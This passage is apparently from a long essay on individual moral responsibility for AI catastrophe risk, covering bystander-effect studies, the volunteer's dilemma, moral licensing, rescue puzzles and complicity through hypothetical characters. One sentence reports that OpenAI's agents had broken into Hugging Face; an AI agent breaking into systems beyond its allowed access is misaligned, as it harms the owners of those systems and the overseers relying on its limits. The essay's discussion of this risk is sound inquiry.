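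| Onlookers, including the student | Students | Reported before the voice cut out | Average time to respond | Chance of a report from at least one onlooker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies Darley and Latané's formula, $1 - (1-P)^n$, where $P$ is one onlooker's chance of responding and $n$ is the number of onlookers. These groups are hypothetical, since every student was really alone. Each student was much less likely to help when she believed that four others were listening, but the victim's chance of getting help within two minutes hardly changed, although he would have waited longer for it. After 45 seconds, about half of the students who thought they were the only onlooker had helped, while none of those who thought they were among five had done so.

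The students who stayed in their rooms were worried about the victim. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still torn about whether to help. Hortensius and de Gelder later proposed that the presence of other people increases a bystander's distress, which makes freezing more likely. The students said they knew others were listening but that this had made no difference to what they did. In fact, they helped less often when they thought more people were listening, so Joyce has reason not to put too much trust in her own feeling that she isn't leaving AI to other people.

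### The smoke-filled room

In another experiment published in 1968, Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. According to *Bystander Apathy*, an essay on LessWrong, 75% of students who were alone left to report the smoke, but somebody reported it in only 38% of groups of three students, and in only 10% of cases when a student sat with two actors who ignored it. According to a textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, the 38% was three groups out of eight, and nobody in the other five spoke up even when smoke had filled the room.

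If three people had each acted independently with a 75% chance, at least one would have reported the smoke about 98% of the time, because $1 - 0.25^3 \approx 0.98$. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap between 98% and the observed 38% is very large. A group in the smoke-filled room was much less likely to act than one person, while a group over the intercom had been about as likely. The difference is probably because the students in the room could see one another, and each kept a straight face while checking whether the others looked alarmed.

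Seeing other people stay calm may therefore discourage action more than merely knowing they exist. As far as the students knew, they were in danger themselves, yet most of the groups stayed in their chairs. An AI catastrophe would threaten Joyce too, but she can't count on self-interest to make her act if everyone on the ward seems untroubled.

### Street fights on camera

Later research is more encouraging. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others made a person less likely to help, by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when people thought the situation was dangerous, when the bystanders weren't strangers, and when the other bystanders were real participants rather than actors told to do nothing. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites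 this work as showing that the effect does not hold in dangerous emergencies and can even reverse. That slightly overstates the finding, because Fischer and colleagues report that danger generally weakens the effect and claim it disappeared only in certain dangerous cases.

*Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined 219 silent recordings of public arguments and fights in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander helped in 90.9% of them. On average, about sixteen bystanders were present and just under four stepped in. The odds that somebody would help rose by a factor of 1.1 with each extra bystander.

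Philpot and colleagues defined help broadly enough to include an open-handed gesture to calm someone down, and the cameras covered only city centres with plenty of bars. They also stress that they did not test whether each individual was less likely to help in a crowd, which may well have been the case. About three quarters of the bystanders did nothing, but the victim usually got help anyway, because it takes only a few people out of sixteen to separate two drunk people.

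### The volunteer's dilemma

A group can leave a job undone even if nobody in it is confused or callous. Suppose Hanna and nine other researchers use the same software to test models for concealment, and each has noticed the same bug. Reporting it takes an afternoon. If anyone reports it, the developers will fix it and save each researcher ten afternoons, and a second report adds nothing.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this sort of situation in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. Let $c$ be the cost of acting, $b$ the benefit to each person if anybody acts, $N$ the number of people and $q$ the probability that each of them abstains. Someone who acts gets $b - c$ for certain. Someone who abstains gets $b$ unless all the others abstain too, which is worth $b(1 - q^{N-1})$ on average. If acting were the better choice, everybody would act, and then each would prefer to leave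 it to the rest. If abstaining were better, nobody would act, and each would prefer to step in. When everyone reasons alike, the only stable point is where the two are worth the same:

$$b - c = b\left(1 - q^{N-1}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{\frac{1}{N-1}}.$$

The chance that nobody acts is then

$$q^N = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{\frac{N}{N-1}}.$$

For Hanna's bug, $c/b$ is 0.1.

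| People who could act | Each person's chance of acting | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 6% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% |

This failure is the opposite of the unilateralist's curse, in which a larger group makes it more likely that somebody does something nobody should do. However large the group, the chance that nobody acts never rises above $c/b$, so making the job easier helps a good deal. If the developers had a form that took a tenth of an afternoon to fill in, that upper limit would fall from 10% to 1%.

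Duplicated work is far more likely here than inaction, but it wastes less time. With ten researchers, there is about a 70% chance that two or more will spend an afternoon reporting the same bug. On average, the group loses about 1.3 afternoons to duplicate reports and about 7.7 to inaction. Each researcher ends up nine afternoons better off on average, the same as if she had reported the bug herself, so she gains nothing from having nine other people who could report it. If the group picked one person to report it, that person would still gain nine afternoons and everyone else would gain ten.

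The formula leaves out nearly everything that went wrong in the smoke-filled room, because everyone in Diekmann's game knows there is a problem. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (Ng and Clifton, 2026) presents a newer model that also includes the ambiguity of the situation and the influence of other people's behaviour.

### Many hands

Reporting a problem may not be enough. Before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* quotes him as saying that he fought to stop the launch and was talking to people who had the power to stop it. The shuttle broke apart and all seven astronauts died. A presidential commission later found that the officials who gave the final approval had not known about the engineers' objections.

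The engineers knew about the danger but couldn't stop the launch, several managers passed along a weaker version of what they had heard, and the people at the top approved what reached them. None of them was waiting for a stranger to step forward. In such cases, Thompson wanted to ask what each official knew and could have done, rather than put all the blame on whoever was in charge or spread it evenly over everybody.

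An AI company could fail in the same way. Pavel's team trains a model, another team tests it, a manager sets the release date and the board sees a summary. Each may do their part properly and assume that someone else would have stopped the process if there were a serious problem. People could overcome the feeling of diffused responsibility by being more conscientious, but that would not solve this problem. The company has to decide who can halt a release and make sure that bad news reaches that person.

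### A slower and more disputed danger

The experiments lasted only minutes, and in Darley and Latané's study no student who had waited more than three minutes after the fit ever reported it. People who fear an AI catastrophe have had years to think, and they can ask each other what they are doing, which the students could not. But those years also give them time to get used to the danger. Fischer and colleagues argue that people help more often in dangerous emergencies because they recognise them faster, and very few people recognise the danger from AI that quickly. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, points out that AI sets off none of our instinctive fears, such as those of heights or large animals with sharp teeth. Joyce's situation is therefore closer to the smoke-filled room than to a street fight.

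Everyone in the smoke-filled room knew equally little, but some of the people who are calm about AI have studied it and think the alarm is mistaken. Their calm is evidence, and Joyce would be wrong to dismiss it as herd behaviour.

The volunteer's dilemma fits Hanna's bug well but fits the whole catastrophe badly, because no single volunteer could prevent a catastrophe. In the game, a crowd of a hundred produces between two and three volunteers on average, about the same as a crowd of ten. That is more than enough to report a bug, but a campaign that needs thousands of people would fail with so few. People may also stay away from a campaign because they doubt it will work, rather than because they are leaving it to others.

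### No fire alarm

In October 2017 Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to AI in the essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. He argued that smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since alarms often go off for no reason. But an alarm lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish. He predicted that no event would do this for AI and that experts would keep disagreeing until very late. Even the people building a technology can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it.

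The fear of looking foolish was real. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune as saying it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". If others felt the same, a researcher in those years could have worked among worried colleagues and thought she was the only one worried.

That explanation is weaker now, because after "Pacing the Frontier" and Politico's poll, people who worry about AI can see that others do too. Yudkowsky's other claim has held up better. The news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face made some people more willing to slow down, but the American president still rejected the idea two months later.

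Even an unmistakable alarm might not be enough to make people act. According to an article that PauseAI cites, survivors of the attacks of 11 September 2001 took six minutes on average to start leaving the towers, and around a thousand people shut down their computers first.

### What other people's inaction is evidence of

Some people who worry about AI think that inaction perpetuates itself. They argue that the odds of catastrophe estimated in surveys are high enough to justify effort on the scale of national defence, yet no government makes such an effort. People notice this and assume that everyone else has found good reasons to ignore the risk, so they ignore it too, which strengthens the same assumption in others.

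If a hundred people have each studied the question and independently decided to carry on as before, Joyce should be less worried. But if one of them studied it and the other ninety-nine copied him, their behaviour gives her little more evidence than one opinion would. From a distance, she can't tell which has happened.

But copying is only one possible cause. Many people accept that climate change is serious and still vote against a carbon tax, because they would pay now and benefit later. Others might think the danger from AI is real but see nothing useful to do about it. Joyce can find out more by asking her colleagues. She learns nothing about the risk from an answer like "Surely somebody is dealing with it", but a colleague who says "I read the arguments, and I don't think such systems would have goals of their own" has given her a reason to consider.

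The essay *Lifeguards* is about that second answer. It was posted on a forum for effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it puts lifeguards around Singer's pond. The child is drowning and the passer-by screams at the lifeguards, but they don't move. The essay then turns to Alice, a college student. When she is asked to think about working on alignment or founding an organisation, she replies that more qualified people must already be responsible for such things. Any of these ideas might suit her badly, so turning them down could be reasonable. Her mistake is that she never considers them, because she assumes without checking that a more competent team exists.

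In a similar experiment, Darley and Latané led five students to believe that the other listener was a premedical student who occasionally worked in a hospital's emergency wards. All five still reported the seizure before the voice cut out. Five people can't establish much, but the explanation is plausible. Treating a seizure takes training, but anyone can walk down a corridor and tell somebody. Similarly, Alice may well need years of study before she can help with alignment, while Joyce needs no qualification to tell her representative that she is worried.

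The essay acknowledges that the lifeguards sometimes have a good reason to stay put, because the child may not be drowning or a clumsy rescue might make things worse. One reader suggested that there might be alligators in the water, and advised people with a new idea to ask the lifeguards whether they had already considered it. Another replied that the need to ask depends on the idea, since an odd research project probably harms nobody if it fails, but a failed attempt to coordinate a community can spoil the next attempt.

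The weak part of *Lifeguards* is its ending, where either you save the children or they drown. This is heroic responsibility again, and it doesn't follow from the lifeguards' failure to move, because a passer-by who can't swim might do better to try to rouse one of them.

### What gets people moving

Gratitude doesn't seem to solve this problem. Dolan (2026), in *Gratitude makes people more helpful, but it doesn’t overcome the bystander effect*, reports a study in which grateful people were more willing to help but still held back when more potential helpers were present. Asking a specific person to help works better. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Thomas Moriarty, a thief took a radio from a blanket on a crowded beach. Of the people on the next blanket, 19 out of 20 tried to stop the thief when the owner had asked them to watch her things, but only 4 out of 20 did when she hadn't.

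Hospitals use the same principle. A rota assigns who leads and who brings the defibrillator when a patient's heart stops, so Joyce doesn't have to look round to see who feels responsible. Responsibility was also clear in the preparations for the year 2000 computer bug. Although the danger was technical and in the future, every company knew which computers it had to check and by what date. Very little of the work on AI risk is so clearly divided. A campaign will probably get more letters to the regulator if it asks Joyce to write by Friday and rings her on Saturday than if it announces "We should all contact the regulator."

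Public commitments work against pluralistic ignorance because they let people see that others are worried. They are most useful where worry is still risky to admit, such as on a team whose manager jokes about doom. A commitment also gives other people something to check. Pavel commits to nothing when he says "I take this very seriously," and his colleagues probably learned little from it.

It also helps if someone visibly goes first. The actors in the smoke-filled room suppressed reporting by sitting still, and one person heading for the door would probably have had the opposite effect. Philpot and colleagues found that several bystanders usually stepped in, which fits this idea, although their figures can't show whether one person's move prompted the others. A European research project listed by CORDIS is now using 4,000 video clips and virtual reality experiments to find out why groups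 act. People can follow a mistaken first mover just as readily, so it is safer to go first with something that others can easily reverse.

Reporting the dashboard result is about as reversible as an action can be. Pavel could post a message under the result saying that he has sent it to the safety team and will write again on Thursday with their answer. His thirty-nine colleagues would then know that somebody else finds it worrying, and whom to ask if there is no update by the end of Thursday.

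## Partial action and whether it is enough

Pavel spent ten minutes on his message about the dashboard. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, so a colleague could reasonably ask whether ten minutes is enough.

Partial action means doing something about a danger, but less than one believes the danger requires. Nearly everything one person does about AI is partial, because the danger requires laws, inspections and research that no individual could supply. Calling an action partial is therefore a weak criticism. The more important questions are how the action compares with what the person owes and why they do no more.

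### A tenth of two incomes

Someone who does their fair share has done less than the danger requires, but they owe nothing more unless they could easily do some of what others have left undone. A token act is one that a person does mainly to relieve their own unease. It is often impossible to tell from the act alone whether it is a fair share or a token act.

Suppose Pavel earns $400,000 a year and can spare $100,000, while Joyce earns $70,000 and can spare $5,000. Each gives a tenth of their income to a safety campaign. Joyce gives $7,000, which is more than she can spare, so she has very probably done more than her share. Pavel gives $40,000 and still has $60,000 to spare, so he may well owe more.

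Other ways of helping can also be either real contributions or tokens. If Pavel signs an open letter, he adds to a number that matters, but he may be signing so that he can stop thinking about the subject. A weekend of campaigning could be a large part of what Joyce owes this year, or just something to mention when friends ask what she is doing about AI. Even a career change can be a token if, for example, an engineer moves to a team with "safety" in its name but keeps doing the same work.

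An act can still be useful when its motive is bad. A petition has the same number of signatures even if half the people signed it to feel better. But someone who acts to relieve unease will tend to pick whatever is nearest and stop once the unease has gone, however much danger remains. Joyce can check her motives by asking whether she would switch to something else if she learned that her weekend had achieved nothing, and if she would rather not find out, what she did was probably a token gesture.

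### Stopping after one step

In *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?*, Weber (2010) describes what she calls single-action bias, a tendency for people to take one step against a risk that worries them and then no more, even when several steps would protect them better. She compares worry to a flag that goes up when danger threatens and comes down after any one action, whether or not it was the most effective.

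Her main evidence comes from farmers in the early 1990s. Those concerned about global warming changed how they farmed, protected their prices on the futures market, or lobbied the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these. In a later study, farmers who could store grain on their own land were less likely to irrigate or to have signed up for crop insurance.

This is fairly weak support. A farmer with a full grain store may need insurance less, or may not have the money for both. Either would be a good reason to stop after one measure, and it is hard to tell from a survey whether he stopped for such a reason or because of a bias. Weber says only that the first action "presumably" reduces the worry.

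A larger survey suggests the opposite. *One and done?* (Noll, Filatova and Need, 2022) analysed answers from 4,688 households in flood-prone coastal areas of the United States, China, Indonesia and the Netherlands. The survey covered eight alterations to the home, such as strengthening the foundations or fitting valves to stop water flowing back up the pipes. Households were more likely to plan any given alteration if they had already made or planned others.

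That counts against any general rule that people do one thing and stop, but it doesn't refute Weber. Intending to do building work is easier than doing it, and anyone who has hired a builder may as well have several jobs done at once. Some households may also just be keener on home improvement than others. Noll and colleagues also found that worry was much less strongly linked to planning a particular alteration once they accounted for the household's other alterations. They suggest that worry helps determine whether people act at all, while their means determine what they do.

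A grain store protects a farm a good deal, so the farmer has an excuse for stopping there. Joyce won't have that excuse if she stops after signing one letter, because one signature barely changes the danger.

### Whether one good deed excuses the next

Moral licensing is a more troubling possibility. People who have done something good may then behave worse, as if they had earned permission. If that happened here, Joyce might give a campaign the signature it asked for and then not volunteer the evening she would otherwise have given.

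In a typical experiment, one group does, imagines or recalls a good deed while a control group does something neutral, and researchers then compare how both groups behave on a second task. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, 2024) reports that a 2015 meta-analysis put the effect at 0.31 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the good-deed group would behave worse about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

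Even that estimate is probably too high. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, and in 2019 one method of correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.18, while another reduced it to slightly below zero. Several replications have failed, including three of experiments from 2009. Each of the three had a 95% chance of detecting an effect of the size its researchers expected.

The two newest meta-analyses suggest when a moral licensing effect might be real. Ferguson (2024) combined 217 results from 31,242 participants who had first done something good. It found a reliable licensing effect only when the second task measured bad behaviour, such as cheating. This is reassuring for campaigners, who mostly want to know whether people who do one good thing will do another.

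*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) covers 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correction for publication bias, the effect was about half a standard deviation when someone was watching and roughly zero when nobody was. The paper proposes that this is because people who have already shown others they are good can relax a little without losing their reputation. However, the figure for observed behaviour is based on only 11 results from 546 people, and its margin of error extends to zero.

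If the explanation is right, a public signature is riskier than a private donation. Pavel's colleagues can see his name on a joint statement, so for some months he may not have to prove that he cares. Joyce's donation is private, so it shouldn't have this effect.

Doing one good thing can also lead people to do more. Donnelly lists experiments in which a costly good deed led to further good behaviour while a free one led to licensing. In others, people kept going if they saw the first deed as a commitment but slackened if they saw it as progress. These distinctions would be useful if they held up, but she says it is "not well-understood" when each effect occurs. None of these experiments was about AI. For now, organisers have no strong reason to fear that a small request will make people less willing to do more, or to expect that people who sign a statement will go on to a career working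 on the problem.

### The children nobody can help

Seeing how much remains undone may discourage people who do help. *Pseudoinefficacy* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2015) is named for a false sense that helping is ineffective, which can arise when people are aware of others they can't help. In the paper's first experiment, 94 Swedish students each received 70 kronor and a letter inviting them to give some of it to a hungry child. Students who read about one child gave 26.5 kronor on average. Those who read about two children, only one of whom would get the money, gave 20.2, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

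This was their only experiment that measured giving, and it is hard to interpret. The second group didn't know which of the two children they would be helping, which may have discouraged them from giving. It also isn't clear whether the donations were real, because the paper describes coins and an envelope but later calls the donations hypothetical.

The remaining experiments measured feelings, chiefly the "warm glow" that people expected to get from giving. In one, 543 Americans rated this feeling from 0 to 100. The average was 54.9 for helping one child, 50.8 if they also saw a second child whom they couldn't help, and 47.1 if they saw six such children. The drop from 54.9 to 47.1 is about a quarter of a standard deviation. But people who could help two children and saw a third whom they couldn't help gave slightly higher ratings than people who saw only the two, though this difference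 could easily have been due to chance.

In the last experiment, Västfjäll and colleagues replaced the six children with unpleasant pictures unrelated to the appeal, including one of a shark. The warm glow fell by about as much. Almost anything upsetting seems able to reduce the pleasure of giving, which would be a problem for a leaflet that describes human extinction and then asks for $20.

Joyce may therefore feel flat after posting her letter even if it was worth sending. But unlike the participants in the experiments, who knew that their money would reach a child, she doesn't know whether her letter will help anyone. Any feeling they had that their money was useless was mistaken, while her feeling that she achieved nothing may be correct, and she can't tell from the feeling itself.

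### Two children in a collapsing building

In 2017 the philosopher Joe Horton published a puzzle that seems to show that doing something can be worse than doing nothing.

A building is collapsing, and it is about to crush two children. A passer-by can do nothing, save one child by letting the rubble crush her arms, or save both children at the same cost to her arms. Two claims seem plausible:

1. She may do nothing, because saving the children would cost her so much.
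2. It would be wrong to save only one, because saving the other as well would cost her nothing more.

But if one option is permissible and another is wrong, she apparently ought to choose the permissible one. So if she isn't going to save both children, she ought to save neither, which is a terrible thing to tell someone who is willing to lose her arms for a child.

Horton proposed revising the first claim. On this view, a passer-by who isn't willing to lose her arms may do nothing, but one who is willing to lose them to save one child ought to save both, and if she won't do that, she ought to save the one. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, sees two difficulties. Everyone who makes a sacrifice was willing to make it, so on Horton's view nobody who made one would have gone beyond their duty. And if two people stay outside, one willing to go in but torn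 and the other never willing, only the first has done wrong, even though the second is more selfish.

Pummer accepts both of the original claims but rejects the inference drawn from them. He imagines one button that saves a hundred children and a second that saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Pressing either will drop the rescuer into a pit of red-hot coals, so she may refuse to press either. Pressing the first is wrong, since the second would harm her no more. By the reasoning in Horton's puzzle, if she isn't going to save the foot, she must let a hundred children die, which is absurd.

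Pummer's alternative is a conditional permission. The passer-by ought to save both children or neither, but if she isn't going to save both, she may save one. Saving only one is wrong because she could so easily have saved both, but it is still better than saving nobody, so it is permissible once she has ruled out saving both. She also has a conditional obligation to save both if she saves at least one. Gordon-Solmon (2020) likewise holds that nobody has to go into the building but that anyone who does must rescue both. Only the loss of her arms could excuse the passer-by from rescuing both children, and she has already accepted that loss.

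### Choosing a worse way to help

People who worry about AI face a milder version of this choice whenever they could do more good without giving up anything more. Suppose Joyce has done her fair share and is thinking of giving one more evening. She could help any one of three campaigns, but all three need volunteers during the same three hours. She has good reason to believe that her time would do three times as much good at the first campaign as at the third, and twice as much at the second as at the third.

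Pummer discusses a similar case with three children. His view implies that Joyce may stay at home, but if she goes out, she ought to join the first campaign. If she isn't going to join the first, she may join the second or stay at home. Joining the third would still be wrong, because ruling out the best option doesn't make every other option permissible.

If she hasn't yet done her share, staying at home isn't permissible either. She then ought to join the best campaign, and if she won't, she ought to join the next best.

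Pummer and Horton both think this reasoning applies to charity, and argue that in many cases it is wrong to give money to a less effective cause even though it would have been permissible to keep it. Pummer acknowledges that their premise is controversial among philosophers who put less weight on consequences. The reasoning also applies to Joyce less often than one might expect, because two ways of spending an evening are seldom equally hard on her. If she dreads telephoning strangers and enjoys running a stall with friends, telephoning is the greater sacrifice, and that can justify choosing the stall. Joyce also has to guess what each campaign will achieve, whereas the passer-by can see both children. If she has looked into it honestly and guessed wrong, she isn't like someone who leaves a child in the rubble.

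The argument is most useful as advice to critics. A friend who thinks Joyce's campaign is a poor use of her time should tell her about a better one. He shouldn't leave her thinking that doing nothing would have been just as good, unless he believes the campaign does harm.

### A viral post or a small protest

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has seen some volunteers become frustrated with protests, which take a lot of cooperation and start small. They prefer to hope that a tweet or a video will go viral and change many minds. One person can make a tweet or video in days or weeks, while a protest movement takes years, but Elmore thinks such posts will usually achieve very little. Some of these volunteers tell her that she can't be taking the danger seriously if her own plans run for several years. Elmore organises protests, so she isn't a neutral judge, but her description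 fits the idea that people pick the action that relieves their worry fastest.

Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic got a response in September 2026 that no small protest could have, though it might seem to vindicate the volunteers. The post had over 150 million views within two days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty.

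But others had posted much the same warning before. According to Lichtenberg, Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got roughly one million. He thinks Coxon's timing was better, because the public had since turned against data centres, and that chance may also have played a part. All three were insiders who had just given up sought-after jobs. A weekend volunteer has no such resignation to announce and is far less likely to be noticed. She loses little by writing a post, as long as she still goes to the protest.

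Even a widely read post may not lead to much. Two days after Coxon's post, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that such warnings leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next." A friend of hers, an arts reporter, had asked her what to do about the coming AI apocalypse, and the post offered no answer. Coxon proposed no law, named no project that anyone could stop, and appealed mainly to other AI researchers. Forlini still saw some value in the post because it might make it easier for others inside the companies to speak up.

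Her complaint is fair if Coxon was addressing the public, as his round of interviews suggests. Pavel could act on an appeal to researchers, but Joyce would have had to work out for herself that she could ring her representative, which other people on social media were suggesting. Many readers in her position presumably agreed with everything he said but did nothing about it.

### Living normally with a 10% risk

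People who fear an AI catastrophe often hear that they don't really believe what they say. The argument is that someone who truly thought there was a 10% chance of catastrophe would live very differently than they do.

The first step is weaker than it sounds. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, there is a 90% chance that Joyce will need her pension and her children will need their exam results. Someone who plans sensibly for both possibilities will spend most days much like someone who has never heard of the danger. The charge would be fairer against a person who says catastrophe is 90% likely within ten years and still pays the maximum into a pension.

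Joyce may also lack useful options. Even on the optimistic figures for her safety law, an evening of campaigning gained her less than a minute and a half of her own waking life. If a doctor told her that she had a 10% risk of a fatal disease and offered a three-hour treatment that gained her as little time, she could refuse it and still believe the diagnosis.

A person who fears an AI catastrophe could have better options and still live much as she does now. If morality allows people to give their own lives extra weight, as Scheffler proposed, she can believe in the danger and still think she is entitled to keep most of her evenings for herself. Her behaviour then shows what she thinks she owes, and a critic should argue with her about what she owes.

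Weakness of will is a less flattering explanation. People often fail to do what they think they should. Many smokers accept that cigarettes may kill them, and the fact that they keep smoking doesn't show that they think it's safe. The usual sign of weakness of will is a series of broken resolutions. Pavel may have resolved every week since spring to raise a concern, and may be ashamed that he hasn't. He would have had no reason to make that resolution if he didn't believe in the danger.

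People can also believe in a danger without feeling afraid. Weber argues that people who learn about a risk from statistics tend to worry less than the risk warrants, because worry comes mainly from experience and vivid associations. She is writing about climate change, but a percentage from a survey of AI researchers is a similarly abstract way to learn about a risk. Joyce could sincerely accept the 10% as her own estimate and still not feel afraid.

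Some people who say the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% don't believe it. They may have picked up the figure from friends or find that it makes them sound well informed. One way to find out is to ask what they would do differently if the chance were one in a million. If they can't think of anything, not even a different vote or different advice to a friend considering a job in AI, the 10% figure has little effect on their thinking.

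How strongly a normal life counts against someone's sincerity depends on what they could have done instead. Suppose an acquaintance is 70% sure that Joyce means what she says. Suppose also that 80% of sincere people in her position would live as she does, and 95% of insincere ones. (These numbers are invented.) Once he learns how she lives, the probability that she is sincere should be

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.95} \approx 66\%,$$

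which is hardly lower than before. Pavel has more opportunities, since he can report a worrying result or put his name to a statement at little cost. If only 30% of sincere people in his position would do none of these things, against 90% of insincere ones, and he does none of them, the same calculation takes him from 70% to 44%. The charge of insincerity is therefore much more reasonable against someone who passes up cheap and useful things to do.

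When people act on a warning at their own expense, that is good evidence that they believe it. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, not long before the company was due to go public, and Forlini takes this as a sign that he meant what he said. His choice would be hard to explain otherwise, although it doesn't show that the warning is true. Evan Hubinger, who publicly backed him, made no comparable sacrifice and still works at Anthropic. But his job there is to work on the danger, so keeping the job is weak evidence that he doesn't believe in the danger.

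## Helping to build what one fears

Evan Hubinger thinks AI could kill everyone, and he works for a company that builds it. In 1973 Bernard Williams described a fictional chemist called George who faced a similar problem.

George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and the family depends on his wife's job, which strains them all. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and says he can't accept. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the post will go to a rival who has no scruples and would probably push the research along faster. He is making the offer partly because this rival alarms him.

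If only results matter, George should take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams expected many people to wonder whether that could be the right answer. His explanation, known as the integrity objection, is that people build their lives around commitments, and George's opposition to these weapons is one of his. Judging only by results requires him to set that commitment aside because of what someone else is prepared to do. Williams thought this would cut George off from his own convictions and was literally an attack on his integrity.

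Some commitments, such as a convinced racist's, don't deserve protection, so the objection works only if George is right, or at least reasonable, about the weapons. A critic might add that he is protecting his own moral purity at the expense of the people whom the rival's weapons will kill. Williams replied in a later essay that a man can refuse because he hates what the weapons do, without thinking about his own purity. This answers the charge of vanity but not the complaint that other people bear the harm of his refusal.

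George also has information that real people seldom have. The older chemist has told him who would get the job and how that person would do it. Pavel can only guess who would replace him.

### Carrying wood to a bonfire

Suppose some people are building an enormous bonfire in a forest during a dry summer and promise to be careful. Joyce walks past without trying to stop them. Pavel takes a paid job carrying their wood. Neither wants the forest to burn. If it does, Joyce will have failed to prevent the fire, while Pavel will have helped build the bonfire that started it.

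Anyone who accepts negative responsibility will compare only how much Pavel and Joyce could each have changed. Most people would judge Pavel more harshly, and they have good reasons. His wood helped burn down the neighbours' houses, so they have a complaint against him that they don't have against Joyce. He could also have met his duty by earning his living some other way, whereas Joyce could spend her whole life looking for fires to prevent and never finish. The demandingness objection is therefore a much stronger defence for her than for him.

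Complicity is moral involvement in a wrong or a danger through contributing to what others do. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), bases it on taking part in a joint project. He gives the example of the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. If we judged each man only by the difference he made, we would find hardly anyone at fault. Kutz holds each of them accountable for what they did together, because each meant to do his part. On this view, Pavel can't clear himself by showing that the training runs would have succeeded without him.

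The comparison is imperfect, because the crews at Dresden meant to burn the city. Pavel and his colleagues mean to make a useful product and hope nobody gets hurt. But together they are knowingly risking other people's lives, and Pavel is accountable now for his part in that, whether or not a catastrophe follows.

The physician Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They judge it by how bad the main wrong is, how much the helper contributes to it, how freely and knowingly the helper acts, and whether the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. They roughly multiply the first three and add something for the fourth. So a small contribution to an enormous wrong can be serious, but someone who couldn't have known about the wrong is not to blame at all. A canteen cook at Pavel's company contributes a little,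 since engineers have to eat, and she may never have heard of the danger. The chief executive contributes far more and chose the goal. Pavel is somewhere in between, but his knowledge counts against him, because he puts the risk at 10%.

Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity is sometimes the right choice. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, aid agencies fed refugees in camps across the border in Zaire, where men who had organised the killing were in control and took some of the food. The agencies that stayed were helping murderers, but leaving would have abandoned huge numbers of hungry people. People who are complicit therefore need a good reason for what they do, but they may have one.

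### "If I don't, someone else will"

The reason people give most often is replaceability, the claim that if one person declines a job someone else will do it, so that declining changes little. For Pavel, the argument goes like this:

1. If he leaves, his company will hire somebody else.
2. The new engineer will do the same work in much the same way.
3. So his leaving would not make a catastrophe noticeably less likely.
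4. Doing a job is wrong only if refusing it would make things better.
5. So he does nothing wrong by staying.

The first premise is only partly true. Pavel's company could certainly fill his post, but it would probably hire from another AI company, which would then have a vacancy of its own. When an engineer leaves the field, pay for the others rises slightly. That attracts some newcomers, and it also leads companies to employ fewer people than they would have. Suppose a 1% rise in pay increases the number of willing engineers by $s$ percent and reduces the number that companies want by $d$ percent. One departure then lowers the total number at work by

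$$\frac{d}{s+d}$$

of an engineer. If $s$ is 3 and $d$ is 1, the field loses a quarter of an engineer, and if the two are equal it loses half. The loss is larger when the skill is rare, because higher pay can't quickly produce more people who have it.

The replacement may also be worse at the job. If Pavel's company has an 80% chance of filling his post with someone who gets 90% as much done, on average it keeps $0.8 \times 0.9 = 72\%$ of his output and loses 28%.

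That loss matters because the harm at stake is so large. Suppose Pavel's company accounts for a quarter of the 10% risk, divided equally among 2,000 technical staff. His share would be one chance in 80,000 of killing 8 billion people, or 100,000 expected deaths. Adjusting for replaceability would reduce this to 28,000. These figures are as uncertain as the estimate of 800 lives for Joyce's evening, but they show that a person can still bear a great deal of responsibility after a large discount.

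The argument changes if the next person would be more dangerous. George would do some good by taking the job, because his rival is worse. Pavel could make a similar case, since he reported the odd result on the dashboard when 39 colleagues hadn't. But he spent ten minutes on that message and the rest of the year making models more capable. Almost anyone can also claim that a successor they haven't met would be worse. The claim is much more convincing from someone who decides whether to release a model than from someone who keeps training runs from crashing.

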